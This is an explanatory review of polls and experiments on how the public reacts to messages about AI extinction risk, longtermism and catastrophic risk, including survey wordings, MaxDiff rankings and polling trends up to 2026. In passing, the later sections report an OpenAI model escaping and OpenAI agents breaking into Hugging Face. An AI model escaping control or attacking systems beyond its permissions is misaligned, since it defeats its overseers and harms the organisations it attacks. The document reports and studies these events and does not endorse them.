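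The moderate wording for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial wording was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

People generally liked the controversial wordings less, but the gap varied a lot between causes. Rethink Priorities highlighted large gaps for farmed animals and for digital sentience, the idea that AI systems might one day be conscious and need protection. It found no gap for climate change or pandemics. AI is in neither group, which suggests that mentioning extinction made the cause less popular, but not by as much as mentioning campaigns against meat did for farmed animals.

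Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret. The moderate wording includes the reassuring word "safe" and specifies what the movement would do (research and regulation), while the extinction wording includes "threats" and is vague about the remedy. People could prefer the moderate version for any of these reasons, and Rethink said it would need to test more wordings to find out whether the word "extinction" itself puts people off.

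Rethink's controversial wording for pandemics mentioned man-made illnesses that could threaten "the destruction of humanity", and people liked it as much as a bland sentence about strengthening health systems. Rethink suggested that Covid had made such language sound less alarmist, but also said that its two pandemic wordings might have been too similar. If familiarity explains the result, reactions to AI extinction measured in 2024 may already be out of date.

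Neither wording tested Alexander's pitch. "The extinction of humanity" could mean the death of everyone the respondent knows or the loss of all future generations, and the survey didn't specify which.

### Why did longtermism come last?

Moss offered several explanations when a reader asked why longtermism had done so much worse than global catastrophic risk reduction. People may not know what the word means, or they may dislike any "-ism" because it sounds like an ideology. The description of longtermism is abstract, whereas the one for catastrophic risk reduction names nuclear war and asteroids. The longtermism description also puts the benefits "hundreds or thousands of years away", while preventing a catastrophe helps people now as well.

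The American survey of names and descriptions can partly test two of these explanations. People who read only descriptions rated longtermism poorly without seeing the word, so the name cannot be the whole problem. People who read only names also rated it poorly, so the phrase about hundreds or thousands of years cannot be the whole problem either. Both groups may have reacted to the same thing, since the word "longtermism" already suggests putting the distant future first. But it is just as possible that one group disliked an ugly name and the other disliked a badly written description.

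The survey cannot show which part of the description people disliked, because that description differs from those of the other items in several ways. It is about the far future, makes a moral claim, and mentions no danger or remedy. It also calls longtermism a "view", while most of the other items are fields or movements in which people do something.

Some of the other items give hints. People liked the description of global priorities research better than its name, even though the description was very abstract (identifying the most pressing issues facing humanity and working out how to address them), so abstraction alone doesn't seem to put people off. They also preferred the description of existential security to its name. That description included the long-term aim that threats to humanity's existence and flourishing should be low and *remain* low, but it first listed pandemics, nuclear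 war and dangerous technology. The pandemic message in MacAskill's list also combined a concrete danger with the long-term future. All of this fits the idea that people will accept a long-term purpose if it comes with a danger they can picture, but none of it is a controlled comparison.

Another difference, which Moss did not mention, is that Rethink's description of longtermism doesn't refer to people. MacAskill's definition is about the interests of future generations, and a longer version mentions grandchildren and their grandchildren. Rethink replaced the generations with "the long-term future". Two of the three earlier messages that did best were about children and grandchildren, so this may partly explain why the two sets of results look so different. The results don't contradict each other, since a person can care about a great-grandchild and not care about the year 4000.

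A simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would show different people versions of a sentence about longtermism that differ in only one part, so that some read "hundreds or thousands of years away" and others read "our grandchildren and their grandchildren". Another pair of sentences could differ only in whether they mention a concrete danger. Rethink has already used this method to compare two names. For respondents who saw names and descriptions together, it randomly titled the paragraph about pandemics and nuclear war either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction".

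Rethink Priorities cautioned that some longtermist messages might still beat some messages about catastrophe, since it had tested only one description of longtermism and its earlier work had found big differences between messages. One reader suggested that attacks on short-term thinking might be more popular than longtermism, because most audiences applaud them. Moss agreed that this could work as an argument but doubted that anyone could build a movement under the name of opposing short-termism.

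The researchers still concluded that advocates might do better to promote AI safety and pandemic work directly, or under the heading of global catastrophic risk. Much of the work that longtermists recommend concerns these two causes, and the public likes both more than it likes longtermism. This supports Nanda and Alexander's suggestion to drop the philosophy when talking to newcomers, but not their suggestion to warn people that they and everyone they know might die, because no survey in the set included that warning. Respondents gave global catastrophic risk reduction good ratings based on a calm paragraph that didn't mention extinction or tell them that they were in danger themselves.

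### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The surveys also asked people to explain their reactions in their own words, and Rethink promised a post about the answers. The answers might show whether respondents misunderstood longtermism, distrusted it, or understood it and disagreed. In March 2025 the team wrote on Manifund that a post on them was in draft. The team does not mention the post in its later updates there.

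The team also tested slogans for the main effective altruism website. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025), which Devangana Prasad wrote with Moss's help, describes a survey of 1,453 American adults in which every tagline containing "doing good better" or "do good better" did worse than the alternatives. Because the taglines also differed in other ways, the team compared matched pairs in a second survey of 1,006 people. One pair, for instance, was "a framework for doing good better" and "a framework for doing the most good". People were considerably more willing to support the version with "the most good", and more interested in learning about it. *Doing Good Better* is also the title of an earlier book by MacAskill.

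The result affects how much we can conclude from the longtermism results, even though it isn't about the long-term future. If changing three or four words makes a considerable difference to how people react to a slogan, their reaction to one unflattering description of longtermism is weak evidence of how they would react to the view itself. A reader of the post guessed that "doing good better" annoys people because it implies that they have been doing good badly. Longtermism could annoy people for a similar reason, since calling the distant future a key moral priority implies that the listener has neglected it, but nobody has tested this.

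The team also varied the noun in a sentence describing effective altruism. "Philosophy" and "movement" made people slightly more curious about it than "project" or "research field". The differences were small, and being curious about effective altruism is not the same as liking longtermism, but the result is weak evidence against the theory that people recoil from anything that sounds like a philosophy.

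Rethink had also planned more realistic experiments, in which each person would see one advertisement and could sign up to a mailing list, but the 2025 surveys measured only what people said they would support or like to learn about. In its latest update on Manifund, the team said it expected its next studies to compare AI framings with general effective altruism framings, and did not mention testing longtermism again.

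## Do messages about AI extinction persuade people in experiments?

Rethink Priorities' surveys measured how appealing people found a cause. Other researchers have tested warnings about AI directly, usually by comparing an extinction warning with warnings about jobs, children or the environment. Extinction warnings do much worse in these comparisons. Fewer experiments have measured whether people worry more, or think a catastrophe more likely, after reading about it. Those results are more encouraging for advocates, although the changes are often small and fragile.

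### Extinction against other harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation and two coauthors from other organisations tried to find out which warnings would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

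The team used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. A message that people picked equally often as most and least compelling scores about zero.

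Jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most even scores, which suggests the theme works regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. According to the abstract, it did worst across all demographics, but the detailed results are a little less uniform. It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

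Three messages are a small sample of what an advocate could say about extinction, and one badly received message can lower a whole theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a single message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") did so badly that without it the theme would have averaged about zero. The paper still concludes that the theme matters more than the wording, because jobs and children beat the other themes in every message style. That may well be right, but MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded some readers.

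Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that comes closer to measuring action. It had described the plan in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Separate groups would read about different harms, and the researchers would then see whether people took a real step such as signing a petition. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that a technology founder posted on the effective altruism forum, the trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The Lab registered its design in advance and scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. The essay gives these scores:

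| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scores exactly 100, so the Lab probably rescaled the index, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers everyone, whatever they had read, so we can't tell from it whether messages about extinction produced fewer signatures than messages about other harms.

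Both tests ranked extinction last, but different themes came first. Jobs ranked first in the United States and scored only 58 in Britain. This may be partly because the tests used different lists of harms, and the American list had no environmental theme. The Seismic team's focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the threat with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is consistent with this, since its pessimistic statement about work made people want politicians to intervene but didn't make them more willing to sign a petition. An advocate who switches from extinction to jobs because of the American ranking could therefore win more agreement without getting more signatures.

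The founder's essay also compares events outside the laboratory. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, held its biggest protest yet in London in February 2026, attended by about 300 people. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is weakened by the fact that signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest, and people who live beside a building site have a personal stake in it.

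### Headlines about catastrophe

In April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about the benefits of AI. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased people's fear of catastrophe.

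These experiments were large and compared people who had read different things, so they give better evidence that extinction warnings have an effect than a ranking does. But they measured only what people said they feared, not what they did about it.

Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing critics' claim that dramatic talk about human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing. Participants who read catastrophic headlines did not become less worried about present problems such as biased decisions or lost jobs, and they were still much more worried about these problems than about catastrophe.

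That result is evidence against one criticism of advocates, and it helps to explain why their messages do worse than others in tests. People can take a warning of extinction seriously and still give it lower priority than a problem at work.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines the premises of the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms, and finds the claim largely unsupported. Part of the evidence is that attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside discussion of existential risk. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because interest in all AI topics has grown since ChatGPT, and attention to immediate harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

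A survey of individuals also can't show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Zurich result weighs against the idea that individuals get distracted but leaves open what extinction talk does to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with a fixed staff has to divide its staff between them.

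### Arguments and probabilities

Nanda and Alexander both expected the main disagreement with newcomers to be about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tested arguments on that question with the American public. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the main cases for concern that the group had compiled, with selected counterarguments. One of the arguments for concern is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, that they won't manage to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to achieve them.

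AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total. Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again.

At first the arguments seemed to backfire. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate after reading, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, and many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers eventually traced this to the counterarguments printed underneath each argument. When they removed these, estimates rose overall. An advocate in a debate can expect an opponent to raise the counterarguments.

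The main poll had 500 participants and included no counterarguments. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. About 20% of participants (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% kept the same figure. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time. So the poll is consistent with a small effect and, less plausibly, with none.

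The researchers also included a fake argument, introduced in the same words as the real ones, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst of the eleven at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. These results are a reason for caution about tests that ask people what they find compelling, including the MaxDiff test.

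Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates of extinction risk most, for example that AI could speed events up beyond people's control or give them catastrophic tools. Arguments about hostile new agents raised them less. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, though campaigners use it most in public. Its text reported that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but many participants had already named a higher figure, so one commenter suggested that the experts may have reassured them. The ranking is uncertain because each argument had only about 45 readers, and AI Impacts calls its survey small and scrappy.

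The starting estimates may be more informative than the changes. They averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, far above the 1% that Nanda thought enough to justify working on AI. If people meant these numbers, advocates would hardly need to argue about probability. The same commenter doubted that they did, arguing that the world would look quite different if the median person expected a one in nine chance of extinction. Participants also gave substantially lower answers when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%" than when they used a slider or typed a number.

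Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got far more encouraging results from a pilot study of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family. Each person spent about three minutes on one of four texts: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of why AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% more supportive of federal regulation.

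These numbers are much higher than AI Impacts' partly because Wilson asked people how the text had changed their concern, instead of measuring their concern before and after they read it. His question encourages people to report a change out of politeness. He also had no comparison group that read an unrelated text, which might have reported a change as well.

Wilson also misreads one of his statistics. He takes an effect size of 0.228 to mean that the texts had a moderate impact on concern, but he calculated it by comparing the four texts with one another. It measures how far apart their averages were and would be just as large if none of the texts had worked. Those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The story about gradual loss of control scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest. AI Impacts likewise found that less exotic arguments did better, so it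 may be worth properly testing whether they are more persuasive.

Longer exposure might have a larger effect, as it seemed to at the Harvard talk, but a campaign can't count on strangers to listen for an hour.

None of this shows whether people think about AI when nobody brings it up. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, let people list risks in their own words. About 7% of its American respondents and 11% of its Dutch ones included AI, according to Rethink Priorities, which later used the same format with about 1,500 British adults. Rethink thinks the open question gives insight into people's spontaneous perceptions, but it takes too much time and money to include in the largest surveys. So although the typical person gives extinction by AI a sizeable probability when asked about it, roughly nine in ten people don't mention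 AI when listing risks themselves. A message could be useful just by bringing the danger to mind, which a test that records only changes in people's estimates would miss.

### Why does extinction come last?

Trippenbach and his coauthors explain their result with three ideas from psychology. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

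One idea is that people underestimate exponential growth, which could explain why many readers find scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself unrealistic. It is less clear why this would make a message less persuasive when it is short enough to compare with three others on a screen, since simply claiming that AI could wipe out humanity doesn't require readers to extrapolate exponential growth.

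The paper puts more weight on the fear of death. Terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, holds that reminders of mortality make people anxious, and that they respond by clinging to their self-esteem and worldview and dismissing the reminder. On this account, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then leads them to reject it. The paper suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, and that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to.

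The theory is less secure than this suggests. In the Many Labs 4 replication project, about twenty laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found no detectable effect of thinking about death, though defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. Much of the other evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also fits the theory badly. Internet searches about AI and suicide jumped when newspapers reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had taken his own life. Focus-group participants kept returning to such cases, and messages about children did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about existential risk.

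A supporter of the theory could reply that a stranger's suicide doesn't threaten the reader, but that reply doesn't work for weapons of mass destruction. The authors consider a similar objection based on the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which portrayed a nuclear war and changed public opinion. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers who knew about Hiroshima, many of whom had lived through the Second World War. This seems right, but it means that people can face the thought of mass death when the cause is familiar. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about catastrophe reported more fear of it, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to dismiss such messages.

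The remaining idea is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nothing in their experience resembles an AI takeover. The Engagious focus groups of July and August 2026 are the best evidence for something like this, although they suggest that people need a real example more than a personal one. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings, which had failed to convince conservatives, with a plain account of the OpenAI model's escape and its attack on the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

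Engagious can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the incident, because it had also changed other parts of the script. The new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, the more believable threat seems to have made people less defensive, when it should have made them more defensive if fear of death were the main obstacle. Seismic, Social Change Lab, AI Impacts and the Zurich researchers all ran their tests before the incident. An extinction message that included a real case might not come last today.

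Messages about extinction may also lose for a simpler reason than avoidance, which is that people think other problems matter more. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the 2023 statement on extinction, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other priorities matter more, with climate change a frequent example. People can give a sensible reason when they are actually afraid, so this doesn't rule out avoidance. Taken at face value, though, their answers show that they weighed the danger against others and ranked it lower. A MaxDiff question forces the same comparison, so a topic that people rank below climate change will lose even if it doesn't frighten them.

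People may also respond more to problems they can do something about. The founder who reported the Social Change Lab trial concluded that the harms most likely to move people are specific, local, immediate and "fightable". Residents who object to a data centre can go to a planning meeting and vote against a councillor. People warned that AI may kill everyone are usually not given anything comparable to do. None of these tests compared extinction messages with and without a concrete action, though this would be easy to try.

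### Your death or humanity's future

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives two explanations for the same low score, and they predict different results for extinction messages. If people turn away from reminders of their own death, a warning that the human story could end should work better than "you and everyone you know could die", because it is less personal. If people ignore whatever they can't relate to themselves, the warning about everyone they know should work better. Showing each version to a different random group would help to separate the two explanations, and the paper calls for controlled studies of alternative framings.

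None of these experiments compared appeals to people alive today with appeals to humanity's long-term future. Seismic, Social Change Lab and the Zurich researchers compared extinction with other harms. AI Impacts compared reasons for expecting a catastrophe, and its question combined extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive. Some of its wording also leaned towards the long term. The argument about competent machines ends with AI systems directing the future against "long-run human welfare", and someone could accept that conclusion without believing that anybody alive today will die.

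Trippenbach and his coauthors interpret their result as a failure of "diffuse or long-term threats" without immediate personal stakes. That description fits appeals to humanity's long-term potential fairly well, but not Alexander's pitch, which was meant to give the listener an immediate personal stake. The result is therefore clearer evidence against the framing Alexander wanted to drop than against the one he proposed.

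There is also no direct evidence that appeals about people's descendants work, even though messages about children did. The participants in Seismic's focus groups were thinking of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida whose suicide newspapers had also linked to AI. Parents who fear what a chatbot might do to their teenager this year have seen that harm on the news, and they may or may not respond to a warning about their grandchildren's world.

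## Has public support grown since campaigns began to warn of extinction?

Experiments show people a message for a few minutes, whereas campaigners have been warning the public about extinction since the spring of 2023. Pollsters have asked Americans about it throughout, so comparing earlier and later polls gives a loose natural experiment. This comparison is a poor test of the warnings' effect, because they went out to everybody at once, which left no comparison group, and because AI itself changed so much in those years.

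### What the campaigners wrote

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 does not say whether extinction would be bad because of people alive today or because of future generations, so longtermists and parents afraid for their children could both sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes it more of an appeal to people alive today, since most people fear what such disasters would do to them and their families.

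Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a blunter appeal to people alive today in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The preamble mixes framings, starting with the harms closest to everyday life (the loss of livelihoods, freedom, dignity and control), then national security and finally extinction. The title of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" refers to the speed of development and not to any harm.

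None of these headlines mentions future generations. The polls since 2023 therefore provide some evidence about warnings of extinction, but almost none about how a campaign built on humanity's long-term potential would have done.

### Who disagreed with the 2023 statement, and why

Elsey and Moss (2023) polled 2,503 Americans for Rethink Priorities on 2 and 3 June, within days of the statement's publication, and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Without an earlier poll for comparison, we can't tell whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

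To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who rejected the statement. An explanation could fall into several categories. Of these 342 people, 36% thought other problems mattered more, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said people would always control AI (8.8%) or pointed to its benefits (8.8%), and only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction. These percentages are rough because the sample was young, with a median age of 30, and Rethink did not weight it to match the population.

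Many of the people who put other problems first were objecting to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Someone who thinks this may still want governments to act on AI. The signatories presumably chose the comparison to make the danger sound serious, but Rethink warned that comparing AI with other famous dangers might provoke a backlash.

Present-generation framing is poorly suited to people who answered "not yet". One remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another didn't expect a threat on that scale within the next century. A warning that you and everyone you know could die won't persuade people who think the danger will arrive after they are dead. Rethink suggested explaining why preparations have to start early, which doesn't require convincing anyone that the danger is close.

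### Concern about extinction

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement (YouGov, 2023), and 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). The trade publication MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported two more.

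| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, then regained most of that loss. The late 2024 poll had about 1,100 respondents, and YouGov's margin of error for a sample of that size is about four points, too small to explain the fall.

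The April 2023 figure may be somewhat high. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was less than two weeks old, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had come out days before. YouGov also redesigned the question for a follow-up poll, partly because it didn't want an earlier question about the pause to turn people against AI. But even without that figure, the series shows no growth, since concern was 43% in both November 2023 and June 2025.

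A commenter under the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that the question's wording doesn't make clear whether people should consider how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks it nearly impossible might still answer "very concerned" because it would be terrible.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of American adults are liberals and moderates didn't change their minds, the national figure would have risen by four or five points. Conservatives had heard the same warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain the rise.

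Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a similar split on a broader question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023.

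The big jump in Pew's series, from 38% to 52%, came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was spreading and the extinction statement appeared in those same months, so nobody can tell how much of the rise each caused. YouGov's April figure suggests that many people were worried before the statement appeared.

There is also little sign that the Yudkowsky and Soares book moved national opinion. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, before the book came out. When YouGov (2026) asked again about six months after publication, the share was 46%. Most Americans will not have read the book, but a book can matter a great deal to the few thousand people who do.

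### How high AI ranks

A campaign needs people to prioritise AI as well as worry about it, because politicians respond to the issues that people put first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of everyone surveyed, did not name AI.

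It is probably too harsh to say that these voters don't care. Some may be struggling to pay their rent, and others may see no politician offering to do anything about AI. People who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may also not quite believe it. Whichever explanation is right, the number of people who agree with a warning is a very poor guide to how many will base their vote on it.

Other evidence on salience looks much the same:

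- In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. As *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports, they ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.
- In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only 9% mentioned AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.
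- In a YouGov poll from 2023 that offered AI on a list of causes, 17% of Britons picked it. YouGov later found that between 9% and 16% did so in the Western countries it surveyed, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war.

Rethink had two guesses about why more people choose AI from a list than name it unprompted. The idea may not occur to them, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Campaigners could help with the first by repeating the message and with the second by recruiting respected signatories. Reducing that embarrassment was arguably the main achievement of the 2023 statement.

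In a YouGov poll in the spring of 2026, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. Most of the public already agrees with campaigners who want AI laws, but pays little attention to the issue.

### Did the warnings fail?

Trippenbach and his coauthors wrote in November 2025 that, after three years of prominent warnings, there was no mass mobilisation and little strong evidence of more public interest in regulating AI. They relied partly on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the 2023 statement and the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

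This evidence is weaker than it looks. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one huge spike makes the rest look negligible. People who read that hundreds of scientists fear extinction also have no particular reason to search for "AI extinction". The paper acknowledges that search patterns are volatile, react to news and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation, and that figures on donations and membership would be better.

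The polls are better evidence, and up to June 2026 they mostly back the claim that public support has not grown. Concern about extinction had not grown in YouGov's series, Pew's national figure was flat, and AI was a top issue for 6% of voters.

However, the same polls also raise doubts about Seismic's recommendation to lead with jobs and children. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. If worry about jobs made people care about AI as a political issue, more than 6% of voters should have named it, though some may have answered "the economy" instead. Low salience seems to be a problem for every warning about AI, so it doesn't show that the extinction warning is the wrong one.

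### The summer of 2026

OpenAI agents then broke into Hugging Face. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slowing down. Pollsters were asking about these events within days.

The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll for Politico of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

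The thirty-point gap between YouGov's 43% in June 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% is not a reliable measure of growth, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than a question about AI ending the human race. Answers on slowing down depend just as much on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, while Politico's pollsters found 48% in favour of a pause.

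Only questions asked more than once can show a change, and the answers to several of these hardly moved. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but it was only three points above August's, and with 1,277 respondents a difference that small could be chance.

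However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in the United States, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports the same trend in Britain after a week of warnings. The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. This suggests that the public pays attention to such warnings, though following the news takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

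If concern did jump in September, the break-in could have caused it without any campaign, because it directly contradicted people who said in 2023 that AI wasn't dangerous yet or would always stay under control. It could also have made an old message believable, as it seemed to in the Engagious focus groups. Or the messengers may have mattered most, since a man who gives up his job and a chief executive who asks for his own industry to slow down are harder to dismiss than a campaigner. American voters were also heading into midterm elections in which candidates were arguing about data centres and jobs.

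The extinction framing is one of the less likely explanations, because the warnings of September 2026 were much the same as Yudkowsky's in March 2023, when he was already writing that everyone would die. The framing might still have mattered in combination with the break-in, but national polls can't separate their effects, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in the same month as the break-in.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, had worried earlier that only a crisis would make AI a major issue for voters. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. One break-in at a technology company is a much smaller shock. Quinnipiac found that after the break-in, Americans were still more worried about people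 using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

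## How much do people care about those not yet born?

The polls on AI reveal little about concern for future generations, but psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Their findings range from deep concern to almost none, partly because "caring" can mean several things. Most people say that future people matter, but they are only somewhat willing to make sacrifices for them, and hardly anyone puts future people's needs ahead of those of people alive today.

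### Agreeing and paying

While MacAskill was planning his book on longtermism, a researcher helping him surveyed 403 college-educated Americans and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each respondent read two passages. One argued that future generations matter as much as the present one and that society neglects them. The other argued that a larger future population is better and that humanity should eventually settle other solar systems. Respondents then rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including these:

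| Statement (paraphrased) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| We should do more to help future generations | 6.03 |
| People in the distant future matter as much as people alive today | 5.79 |
| We can meaningfully affect things a thousand years from now | 5.44 |
| We can meaningfully affect things a million years from now | 4.34 |
| I would pay five percentage points more tax to help only future generations | 4.25 |

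Support fell from 6.03 to 4.25, barely above the midpoint of 4, when helping meant a tax rise of five percentage points. That is a large increase, though, and nobody asked respondents whether they would pay as much to help people alive today.

Readers on the forum objected that the respondents had just read two articles in favour of longtermism, and that there was no comparison group that hadn't. They also pointed out that people tend to agree with any pleasant-sounding statement, and suggested offering the opposite statement too. The researcher accepted much of this but argued that the ranking of the answers should hold even if the ratings were too high. That seems right for the tax question, since the articles should also have made respondents more willing to pay.

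SoGive, a group that analyses charities, surveyed 502 British people with help from Rethink Priorities and asked them to rate opposing statements. SoGive's *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* gives an average rating of 4.63 out of 7 for the statement that unborn generations are equal in moral importance to people already alive, and 5.02 for the statement that we should give moral priority to people in need now. Many respondents agreed with both, which SoGive puts down partly to the habit of agreeing with reasonable-sounding claims.

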